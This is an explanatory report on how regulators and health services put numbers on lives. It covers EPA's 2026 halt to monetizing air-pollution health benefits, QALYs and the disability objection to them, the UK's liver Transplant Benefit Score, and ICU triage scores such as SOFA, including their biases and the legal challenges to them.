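In January 2026 the debate shifted from which figure to use to whether to use one at all. In its economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 means particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which get deep into the lungs. The agency said it would still quantify emissions, and would resume putting a dollar value on their effects once it was confident enough in its models.

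In the turbine analysis, for example, EPA estimated that the rule would save industry $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate. It gave the change in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, in tons. It described the illnesses and deaths that these pollutants can cause but didn't estimate how many the rule would cause or prevent. A 2024 analysis had put the health benefits of tightening the turbine limits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to the Ars Technica article.

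EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Its shortcut for smaller rules assigns one average health value to each ton of pollution, although a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released in a desert. The agency also argued that effects are less certain where the air already meets the national standard.

Hubbell and Krupnick reply that BenMAP already reports ranges, that the national standard is a policy choice and not a level below which nobody is harmed, and that expert panels have supported counting deaths at low concentrations. They add that EPA still gave dollar figures for costs, which are uncertain too. Hubbell led the team that built BenMAP and so has a stake in this, but the point about costs is hard to answer. Uncertainty about an average per ton is a good reason to publish a wider range, but not to leave out the dollar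 figure for benefits while giving one for costs, since readers will tend to treat the missing figure as zero.

Carrier Management (2026) reported that the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, called the change unprecedented and described it as using a zero value for expected lives saved. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, replied that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* quotes that reply and notes that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reported that Zeldin told members of Congress in May that EPA was developing a more precise way to price health benefits. The agency does not appear to have published the new method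 by early December.

Meanwhile, EPA has repealed larger rules. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a November 2026 analysis from Resources for the Future that Hubbell co-wrote, estimates that the agency's completed and proposed rollbacks for vehicles and power plants will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It also estimates that the health benefits lost from the power-plant repeal alone are worth more than double the savings EPA expects. These model results depend on forecasts of electricity demand, but they give some idea of how much a comparison can leave out.

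### How a QALY is calculated

The VSL puts a price on preventing a death. Health services more often need to compare treatments that lengthen life by different amounts, or that make it better without lengthening it. For a treatment that only lengthens life, the formula is:

QALYs gained = years gained × quality score in those years

A treatment that gives a patient in full health ten more years yields 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs. For a patient with a lasting disability scored at 0.6, the same ten years yield 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs. A health service that pays a fixed price per QALY will therefore pay 40% less to extend the second patient's life.

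The scores come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, according to NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service in England should fund. Patients answer questions about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, they choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible combinations. A mathematical model called a value set then converts each combination into one number.

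Researchers build the value set by asking members of the general public, rather than the patients themselves, to judge how bad different states of health would be. One common method is to ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. Someone who answers "six" gives that state a score of 0.6. In the value set that Britain has used for decades, some of the worst states score below zero, which means that the people in the survey judged them worse than being dead. NICE plans to replace that value set with a newer one after a public consultation, so some patients' scores will change even if their health stays the same.

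NICE compares a drug's cost per QALY with a threshold. Ministers decided to raise the standard range, which went from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 in 2026, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. Regulations in force since 24 March allow ministers to set the standard threshold by direction (UK government, 2026). For very rare diseases, the threshold can reach £300,000 per QALY. A drug that costs £250,000 and adds ten years of life costs £25,000 per QALY for patients in full health, which is at the bottom of the standard range. For patients with a health score of 0.6, it costs about £41,700 per QALY, which is well above the range. NICE's committees also consider other factors, such as the severity of a disease, so a cost above the threshold doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

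For regulatory analysis in the United States, Kearsley values one QALY at $726,000 at a 3% discount rate, more than ten times the British threshold. The American figure is an estimate of what people would pay for health, while the British threshold limits what the health service will pay. Because the service has a fixed budget, a higher threshold can lead to deaths among other patients. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If that still holds and the budget doesn't grow, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY gains one QALY for its patients, while other patients, whom nobody can identify, lose nearly three.

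### The disability objection

Disabled people's organisations object that the QALY treats their lives as worth less. In the 1980s, the philosopher John Harris described the problem as a kind of double jeopardy, in which people who already have the misfortune of a disability also get lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. Someone with a quality-of-life score of 0.6 wants the next ten years as much as anyone else and has just as much to lose by dying.

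Defenders reply that QALYs reward treatments that improve disabled people's health. If a drug raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years without extending their life, it yields 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs, which at £30,000 each would justify spending up to £90,000. Someone in full health couldn't gain from such a drug. A measure that counted only years of life would give the drug no value, even though much of what disabled and chronically ill people want from medicine is relief from pain or more independence.

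That is a good reason to measure quality, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about treatments that keep a disabled person alive without changing the disability. The 40% reduction still applies to those treatments, however well the formula works for other drugs.

Changing who supplies the scores would help only partly. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than people who only imagine having it. If patients with the disability in this example gave it 0.9 instead of 0.6, ten extra years would yield 9 QALYs instead of 6. But a cure for the disability would then gain only 0.1 QALYs per year instead of 0.4, so its value would fall by three-quarters. Because both calculations use the same score, raising it to give more value to extending disabled people's lives also reduces the value of treating their disability.

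### Counting every added year equally

The "equal value of life years gained" measures longer life and better health separately. It counts each year that a treatment adds at the same rate, whatever the patient's health, and also counts improvements in health during the years the patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports it alongside the QALY. The institute counts an added year at the general public's average score, but the table uses 1 to keep the sums simple.

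| Effect of the treatment | QALYs gained | Equal-value years gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds ten years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years at a score of 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Adds ten years and raises the score during them from 0.6 to 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Adds no time, but raises ten existing years from 0.6 to 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

The two life extensions at the top now count equally, but the third row shows a drawback. A drug that keeps a disabled patient alive and also relieves the disability gets no more credit than one that only keeps the patient alive, even though every such patient would prefer the drug that does both. A health service that relied on this measure alone would have no reason to pay extra for that drug. Reporting both measures lets a committee see the difference, but the committee must still decide which one to follow when the results differ.

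### Oregon's list

The first big American attempt to ration care by such scores failed partly because of the disability objection. Around 1990, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state planned to cover as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top. To measure benefit, the commission surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone, asking them to rate different symptoms and limitations.

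The commission's first draft ranked treatments by cost for each unit of benefit, with some strange results. For example, it placed dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. The formula was working as designed, because a very cheap treatment with a small benefit can have a better ratio than an expensive one that saves a life. The commission dropped the strict formula and moved many items by hand. It submitted a list of 709 entries, and the state would pay for the first 587.

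Oregon needed federal permission, and in August 1992 HHS refused it. The department argued that the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act because the ranking relied partly on survey answers that reflected stereotypes about life with a disability. The commission had adjusted the ranking by hand, but this did not fix the problem because the survey still influenced where many items stood. Oregon then removed the quality-of-life ratings, and a new administration approved the revised plan, which still ranked treatments, in March 1993.

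### What American law now forbids

Congress wrote the objection into law in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act bars Medicare, the federal insurance for older and some disabled people, from using cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. It also places a related limit on a federally chartered research institute that compares treatments. It doesn't stop private insurers from using QALYs, or HHS from publishing a price for one.

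People can also get around a ban on a named measure by renaming it. In a joint letter, the Alliance for Aging Research (2023) and other groups supported a wider QALY ban but warned that it would leave room for similar methods with the same effect. They preferred the approach in a rule HHS had just proposed, which covered any tool with that effect.

HHS adopted the rule in May 2024. Under *Value assessment methods* (45 CFR 84.57, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), organisations that receive HHS funding may not deny someone a service, or give them an unequal chance of it, by using "any measure, assessment, or tool that discounts the value of life extension" because of disability. The ban also covers tools used through contracts or licences, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying a score from a software company. According to an HHS fact sheet, the wider rule applies to hospitals, nursing homes,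 state agencies and providers in Medicaid.

An organisation breaks this section only if its tool discounts life extension because of disability and it uses that tool to limit someone's access. A state Medicaid programme that refused a life-extending drug because the patients who need it score 0.6 would probably meet both conditions. A researcher who published the same calculation would not, nor would a programme that used QALYs only to compare treatments for pain.

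The section appears to still be in force in late 2026. HHS has changed or proposed to change other sections of the same regulations. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postpones deadlines for making websites and apps accessible, and *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* proposes to clarify how the regulations treat gender identity disorders. Texas and sixteen other states sued over the 2024 rule that September, mainly because of its provisions on gender dysphoria and on care outside institutions.

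Section 84.57 forbids an organisation to value an extra year of a disabled person's life less than a year of someone else's, but it doesn't clearly forbid counting how many extra years each person is likely to get. A disability that shortens life can still lower a patient's place in any ranking that favours patients likely to gain more years, as some rankings for donated organs do.

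## Ranking patients for a donated liver

The UK ranks most adults who need a new liver by a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which estimates how much longer each is likely to live with a transplant than without one. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used the score since March 2018. The scheme has probably prevented deaths. But it has put many younger patients behind older ones who were no sicker, and for its first three years it rarely offered livers to people with liver cancer. Someone reading the list of facts that go into the score would not see either problem.

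### From donor to offer

Before 2018, a liver usually went to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died, and doctors there chose a patient. They judged need with a score called UKELD, which used only four facts about the patient, according to the British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live*. In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit.

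NHS Blood and Transplant's current procedure, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), gives some patients priority over everyone else when a liver becomes available. They include people who may die within days, children with a rare liver cancer, and people who need a liver together with a heart, lung or bowel. If surgeons can split the liver, a child may get the smaller part.

If nobody in these groups takes the whole liver, the software picks one of two lists at random. It picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, 90% of the time. Otherwise it picks the list for "variant syndromes", conditions such as constant, unbearable itching whose harm a survival forecast doesn't capture well. People on the variant list get offers in order of waiting time.

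On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies blood-group rules, and calculates a TBS for each remaining patient. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. Their transplant centre has 45 minutes to reply, and if it declines, the offer passes to the next patient. The software calculates scores to five decimal places, which is far more precise than any forecast of survival can be. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number goes first.

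Surgeons often refuse the livers they are offered. One patient received 34 offers between 2018 and 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. But while a surgeon can refuse a liver for the patient at the top of the ranking, they can't give it to someone lower down who seems to need it more.

The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain death. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

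### Two forecasts and a subtraction

The policy lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, while Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, put the total number of variables at 28. The patient's facts include age, type of liver disease, five blood results and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours. The donor's include age, cause of death and diabetes. The software uses them to make two forecasts, and subtracts one from the other:

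TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both forecasts cover only the next five years, about 1,825 days. Each starts from a survival curve, which gives the patient's chance of being alive on each day. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of days alive. If a patient's chance of being alive were 80% on each day with a transplant and 20% on each day without one, the forecasts would be 0.8 × 1,825 = 1,460 days and 0.2 × 1,825 = 365 days, and the TBS would be 1,460 − 365 = 1,095.

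The forecast without a transplant measures the patient's need, so a shorter predicted survival raises the score. The forecast with a transplant estimates how well the patient would do with the particular liver on offer, so the ranking can change from one donor to the next.

### Why the forecasts stop at five years

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. A designer who cared only about years of life would want to know how long each patient would live in total. The scheme's designers looked only five years ahead because, in their words, the data "were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one. The target variable therefore clearly differs from what they cared about.

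In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate the benefit for younger patients, who might live for decades with a new liver but could be credited with only five of those years. The designers kept the cap. Narayanan and colleagues note that even a 2024 paper on the scheme that discussed the cap as a limitation didn't mention its effect on younger patients.

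The cap also makes one of the two forecasts nearly useless for ranking. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the forecast of survival after a transplant is roughly four and a half years for most groups. Because this figure varies so little, the ranking depends almost entirely on the other forecast, which the software subtracts from it. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need, even though forecasting survival after a transplant was supposed to be the scheme's main improvement on the old system.

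### How the score treats age

Researchers in Edinburgh tested the score on patients the city's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers calculated the TBS each of them would have had, using synthetic data for information the patients' records didn't include. The table gives the median, or middle, result for two age groups.

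| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| TBS | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the median forecast without a transplant from the median forecast with one gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger, a gap of 624 days. Of that gap, 598 days come from the forecasts without a transplant and only 26 from the forecasts with one. These differences don't exactly match the TBS row, because the median of a set of differences needn't equal the difference between the medians.

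Yet the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. Both had a median UKELD score of 56, and they did not differ on two foreign scores. Some older patients could reach a TBS that would probably bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach it.

This could still be right if older people with the same blood results do die much sooner. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the forecasts inaccurate. Most people on the list get a transplant within a year, so nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. The model therefore has to estimate years of survival without a transplant largely from people who were still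 waiting, who may differ from those who had received a liver.

There are two separate objections to how the score treats age. If the forecasts exaggerate how long young people can wait, the score is factually wrong. Even if the forecasts are accurate, the score reflects a moral choice, because it leaves out any benefit a patient might gain after the fifth year.

### What a longer horizon would change

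In this invented example, we know exactly how long two patients would live. A 65-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. A 30-year-old would live for 3 years without and 30 with. The table shows how many years of life each would gain from the liver if the software counted survival only up to a given number of years.

| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old |
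| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30 − 3 = 27 |

With a five-year cap, the 65-year-old comes first by two years. A ten-year cap gives the same result, because both patients would still be alive at year ten. The order reverses only when the software counts past year 14, after the older patient has died. Real survival is uncertain, so the change would be more gradual, but collecting a few more years of data might help younger patients less than they expect.

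The Edinburgh medians give a rough idea of how easily a lifetime forecast could reverse the ranking. The older group's advantage before a transplant was 598 days, or about 1.6 years, so a younger patient would overtake an older one if expected to live more than 598 days longer than the older patient with the new liver. The true break-even point would be higher, because removing the cap would also lengthen some young people's forecasts without a transplant, but a 30-year-old can easily have twenty more years ahead than a 65-year-old.

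In the example, a lifetime forecast would give the liver to the patient who can wait three years and let the 65-year-old die within one. If another liver were certain to arrive in the second year, treating the 65-year-old first would save both and add 38 years of life between them instead of 27. A score that compares patients for one liver at a time doesn't account for this. But in a permanent shortage, other patients will also need the next liver, which is why Persad and colleagues rejected sickest-first rules.

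### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

The score's other serious fault concerned liver cancer. The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. As a result, if two patients had the same age and blood results, the software could predict that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant meant less need, so having cancer lowered a patient's score. Suppose a patient without cancer was predicted to live 1,600 days with a transplant and 300 without, for a score of 1,300. If the cancer model raised the 300 to 700, the score would fall to 900.

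Cancer patients rarely got livers through the TBS in its first three years, not counting a suspension during the Covid-19 pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. That would explain why having a tumour appeared to improve a patient's chances, but it wouldn't justify telling an individual patient that it had.

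The models were ordinary regressions, so anyone with the documentation could read each weight. Reading the weights didn't reveal the error, because each set could look reasonable by itself. The error appeared only when someone ran similar patients through both models and compared the results.

The critics' argument appeared in *The Lancet* in 2023 and drew replies there. A reader summarised two of them in a comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article. Raj and co-authors said that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that the urgency score the critics preferred also had problems with cancer.

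Recurrence is a reason to lower the forecast with a transplant, not to raise the forecast without one, which is where the error was. The point about stable livers is more relevant, but the blood results should already show much of that stability. The reply about the alternative score is stronger, as the American experience below suggests.

### Repairs to a running system

By then, NHS Blood and Transplant had already revised the models, updating the weights and survival curves behind the TBS on 4 October 2022. In its simulations, updated weights placed more cancer patients at the top of the ranking than the version then in use. The five-year cap stayed in place. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking whether the revision had worked for people with cancer.

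The next change, on 23 May 2023, concerned whether a patient was in hospital. Being in hospital had a statistically significant effect in the models for patients without cancer, but the organisation set its weight to zero after a discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee. It still appears in the policy's list of patient facts, without any indication that it has no effect for most patients.

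An earlier change to the liver scheme was accidental. It took effect on 11 September 2019, at the same time as new rules for kidneys and pancreases, and affected how many patients appeared in the ranking when a liver became available. NHS Blood and Transplant, which calls it an "unexpected and untested change", removed it eight days later. The medical models were not at fault, and a committee that had checked every weight would not have caught the change.

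### A patient who went looking for her score

Most of the public learned about the score from a *Financial Times* investigation published in November 2023. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out about the TBS by accident. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the investigation, her liver doctors knew little about how it worked. When Meredith asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how much age affected the result. She also learned that her doctors couldn't override the score and that she couldn't appeal.

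Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that it was impossible for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed this, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the TBS over the previous three financial years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that it was possible, but judging whether young people had a fair chance would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

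Trivedi also said that patients found the age effect especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease, while older people more often develop it through drinking or other habits. Narayanan and colleagues mention this to show what a survival forecast leaves out. But there is a good reason to leave out the cause of a patient's disease, because taking points away from people who drank would come close to judging their social worth and would require someone to decide how much blame each patient deserves.

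### Did fewer people die?

The best argument for the scheme is that fewer people died while waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) describes how the scheme's designers simulated three ways of ranking patients before the launch: only by need, only by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the list and years of life under each ranking, and chose the difference. In the first two years after the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients did no worse after their transplants. Death rates on the list also became more equal between age groups, so some of the shift in livers from younger to older patients corrected an earlier disadvantage to older patients.

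Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. About 950 adults join the list each year, so a fall from 10% to 6% would spare roughly 38 people a year, but the rate hasn't stayed that low. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers also affected these figures.

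It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the new score. In 2018 the UK also began offering most of these livers nationally instead of regionally, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. A national list ranked by the old UKELD score might have saved many of the same people, since very sick patients no longer had to wait for a donor in their own region.

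Even if the score produced all of the improvement, counting deaths on the waiting list favours a system that treats the most urgent patients first. This measure leaves out the years that young people lose when they die and the years they spend too ill to work. One patient, who waited more than three years and received a transplant at 39, wrote "I wasn't living; I was existing" in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

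### Urgency scores in other countries

The United States and Eurotransplant, which shares organs among eight European countries, rank liver patients mainly by urgency. Both use versions of a score called MELD. The original formula is:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm (ln) of each measure, every doubling of that measure adds a fixed number of points. Doubling the INR adds 7.8 points, doubling creatinine 6.6, and doubling bilirubin 2.6, whether the patient is 30 or 60. The Edinburgh researchers found that neither programme gave older patients priority because of their age.

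A formula that leaves out age can still be unfair to women. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore produce less creatinine, so a woman with the same creatinine result as a man may have worse kidney function. HCPLive (2026) describes this as one of the main reasons for the latest American version, MELD 3.0, which gives women about 1.3 extra points.

MELD can also understate the danger to people with liver cancer, whose livers may work well while a tumour grows. In the United States, a hospital can ask a national review board for an exception that gives a patient more priority than the formula does, and can appeal if the board refuses, according to *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* by OPTN, the national organ-sharing network. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that cancer patients whose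 requests failed had more and larger tumours than those whose requests succeeded. Exceptions put human judgement back into the ranking, but a patient then depends on a hospital that is willing and able to argue the case.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent much of 2025 reviewing the liver scheme, and its review committee presented draft recommendations to patients that September. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to the draft in detail. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. By its account, the draft recommended that:

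- a new score should not use age as an "unadjusted variable";
- a score based on need should include quality of life and more medical facts than UKELD does;
- patients, doctors and others should have a tool for calculating scores;
- patients should be able to appeal against their priority.

The recommendation on age could be met in different ways. If the new score had ignored age and relied on blood results, the two Edinburgh groups would have had about the same priority. But if older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same results, more of them would then die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues are also wary of deleting age, because removing a sensitive fact from a model often fails to remove its effect. They suggest better data, or a limit that keeps the mix of recipients' ages close to what society thinks is fair. For example, the software could maximise predicted benefit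 while reserving a minimum share of livers for people under 40, though somebody would have to choose that share and defend it in public.

Including quality of life would help people who suffer badly without being close to death. Poor health while waiting would move a patient up the ranking, whereas in a QALY it lowers the value of keeping someone alive. According to the draft, doctors don't yet have a well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

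PSC Support points out that the calculator and the appeals process depend on each other, because patients can't effectively challenge a number they can't see. The UK already has a national panel that hears appeals about access to liver transplants, for example from patients who don't meet the usual criteria for the list, but the draft proposed a way to challenge a patient's place in the ranking.

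PSC Support was more worried about whether any of this would happen. It complained that changes experts had agreed for the scheme had still not been made after more than five years. It also asked that, until the new scheme was shown to be fair, centres keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used those livers to help some of the patients whom the score disadvantaged.

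Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the critics who had written to *The Lancet* about the cancer error. There is no public sign that a new score, an official calculator or an appeals process for the ranking had come into use by early December 2026.

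NHS Blood and Transplant has since acted faster on hearts than on livers. On 2 December 2026, it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. Children already have some priority for livers, but patients who join the liver list at 17 or older normally compete with adults of every age.

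## Triage rules when intensive care runs short

When a pandemic or disaster fills an intensive-care unit, staff may have an hour to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, a machine that breathes for people who can't. Doctors call this triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. American states prepare for triage with plans called crisis standards of care. Most of these plans turn a few test results into points, which a hospital's record system can add up automatically.

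### From organ failure to priority

Some plans started with exclusion criteria, conditions that ruled a patient out regardless of other test results. New York's 2015 plan, for example, excluded people with burns so severe that they were very unlikely to survive.

For everyone else, staff usually calculated a SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. Totals range from 0, meaning no organ failure, to 24, the worst possible result. Intensive-care specialists designed the score in the 1990s to describe how ill patients with severe infections were, not to choose between them.

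Many American hospitals adapted a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which White and Lo (2020) described in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The policy gave patients 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for a score of 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11, and 4 for 12 or more. It added 2 points for illnesses that substantially reduced long-term survival, or 4 if the patient would probably die within a year. The patient with the lowest total had the highest priority. Ties were broken in favor of younger age groups, then by lottery.

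Under New York's plan, staff reassessed patients on ventilators after 48 hours and again after 120, and a patient who wasn't improving could lose the ventilator to someone who was waiting.

Suppose a hospital uses the Pittsburgh bands and settles every tie by lottery. Two patients with pneumonia, A and B, need its last ventilator. Patient B has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
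| --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 1 | 0 |
| Brain | 0 | 2 |
| Liver and clotting | 0 | 0 |
| SOFA score | 5 | 6 |
| Priority points | 1 | 2 |

Patient A gets the ventilator, although B's brain is working normally. SOFA measures brain function with a coma scale that gives up to 15 points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. A person who is fully awake but can't speak gets at most 11, which adds 2 points to the SOFA score. Without those 2 points, B would score 4, both patients would be in the top band, and each would have a 50% chance in the lottery. The extra points reduce B's chance to zero even though they are unrelated to B's pneumonia.

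### More visible routes for disability

Some triage plans openly put disabled people at a disadvantage by naming particular disabilities as reasons to deny a patient a ventilator. Alabama's 2010 criteria described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for one.

Frailty scales can have a similar effect. A common one runs from 1, for very fit people, to 9, for people who are dying. It was meant for older patients and relies heavily on how much help someone needs. A healthy 30-year-old who depends on others for all personal care because of an old spinal injury could score 7. In March 2020 NICE advised hospitals in England to use this scale when considering adults for intensive care. After protests, NICE changed the advice within days to say that staff shouldn't use the scale for people under 65 or people with stable long-term disabilities such as cerebral palsy.

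Points for long-term survival count against anyone whose disability shortens life, even if it doesn't affect their chance of leaving hospital alive. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a patient with a SOFA score of 4 and a seriously life-shortening condition had 1 + 2 = 3 points. This gave them the same priority as a patient with a SOFA score of 10 and no such condition, who was in much greater immediate danger.

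A plan may also favour patients who need a ventilator for less time, because each machine can then treat more people. This disadvantages people with weak breathing muscles, who often take longer to recover. New York's plan also endangered people who use their own ventilators at home, because if they went to hospital, staff could apply the triage rules to them and give their ventilator to someone else.

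### The American complaints

Disability organisations began filing civil-rights complaints against state plans in March 2020. On 28 March the Office for Civil Rights at HHS warned hospitals and states not to refuse care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements about a disabled person's relative worth. It then negotiated changes with individual states.

| State and date of settlement | Main objection | Main change |
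| --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama, April 2020 | The plan singled out people with severe intellectual disabilities and dementia | The state withdrew the 2010 criteria |
| Pennsylvania, April 2020 | Particular conditions automatically lowered a patient's priority | The state removed the list and required individual assessment |
| Tennessee, June 2020 | The plan excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease | The state removed the exclusions and stopped counting long-term survival |

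The Tennessee settlement went furthest of these three. The state agreed that hospitals should not give someone lower priority because a disability meant they would need more resources or a longer stay. Staff would also have to adjust the SOFA score when a disability affected it, which would remove Patient B's 2 extra points. Hospitals could not take away a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. Utah agreed to similar changes in August.

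The organisations won these changes to the written rules quickly, in Alabama's case about two weeks after the complaint. Several states activated crisis standards during the pandemic, but there is little evidence that hospitals used a score to refuse anyone a ventilator. Nobody knows how reliably exhausted staff would have adjusted scores for disability.

### Does SOFA work equally well for Black and white patients?

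After the settlements, most states ranked patients by short-term survival, usually with the SOFA score. This is fair to different groups only if the same score corresponds to the same risk of death in each group.

Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*. They studied the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black, and compared each patient's SOFA score with whether the patient died in hospital. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. They found that a widely used triage plan would have wrongly denied the highest priority to 9.4% of the Black patients, or about 2,600 people.

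*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality by Race* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found an error in the same direction among 95,549 intensive-care patients, 17.5% of them Black. Both studies applied triage rules to past patients who had received ordinary care, so they show how the rules would have ranked people, but not how many would have died under them.

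Part of the problem seems to be creatinine, the waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black Americans have higher rates of chronic kidney disease, and someone on regular dialysis can get the maximum 4 points for the kidneys even though the condition is long-standing and under treatment. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from the score, the racial error shrank.

SOFA is also a weak predictor of death for all patients. If you picked at random one patient who died and one who survived from the records that Ashana and colleagues studied, the one who died would have had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For Covid-19 patients on ventilators, whom these plans were meant for, Raschke and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, found a figure of only 59% among 675 patients, while age alone reached 66%. A hospital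 that wanted only the best forecast might replace SOFA with age, which is simpler and slightly more accurate, but this would put almost every older patient last.

### Germany's first ruling

Germany had no triage law when the pandemic began. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive-care and emergency medicine, which gave priority to patients who were more likely to survive. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from being disadvantaged in triage. In July 2020 the court refused to issue an emergency order because hospitals were not about to run out of beds.

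On 16 December 2021 the court upheld the complaint of eight of them in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. Parliament can usually choose how to protect people from discrimination by others, and whether that requires a specific law. The judges held that it had to act in this case because lives were at stake and disabled patients could not protect themselves.

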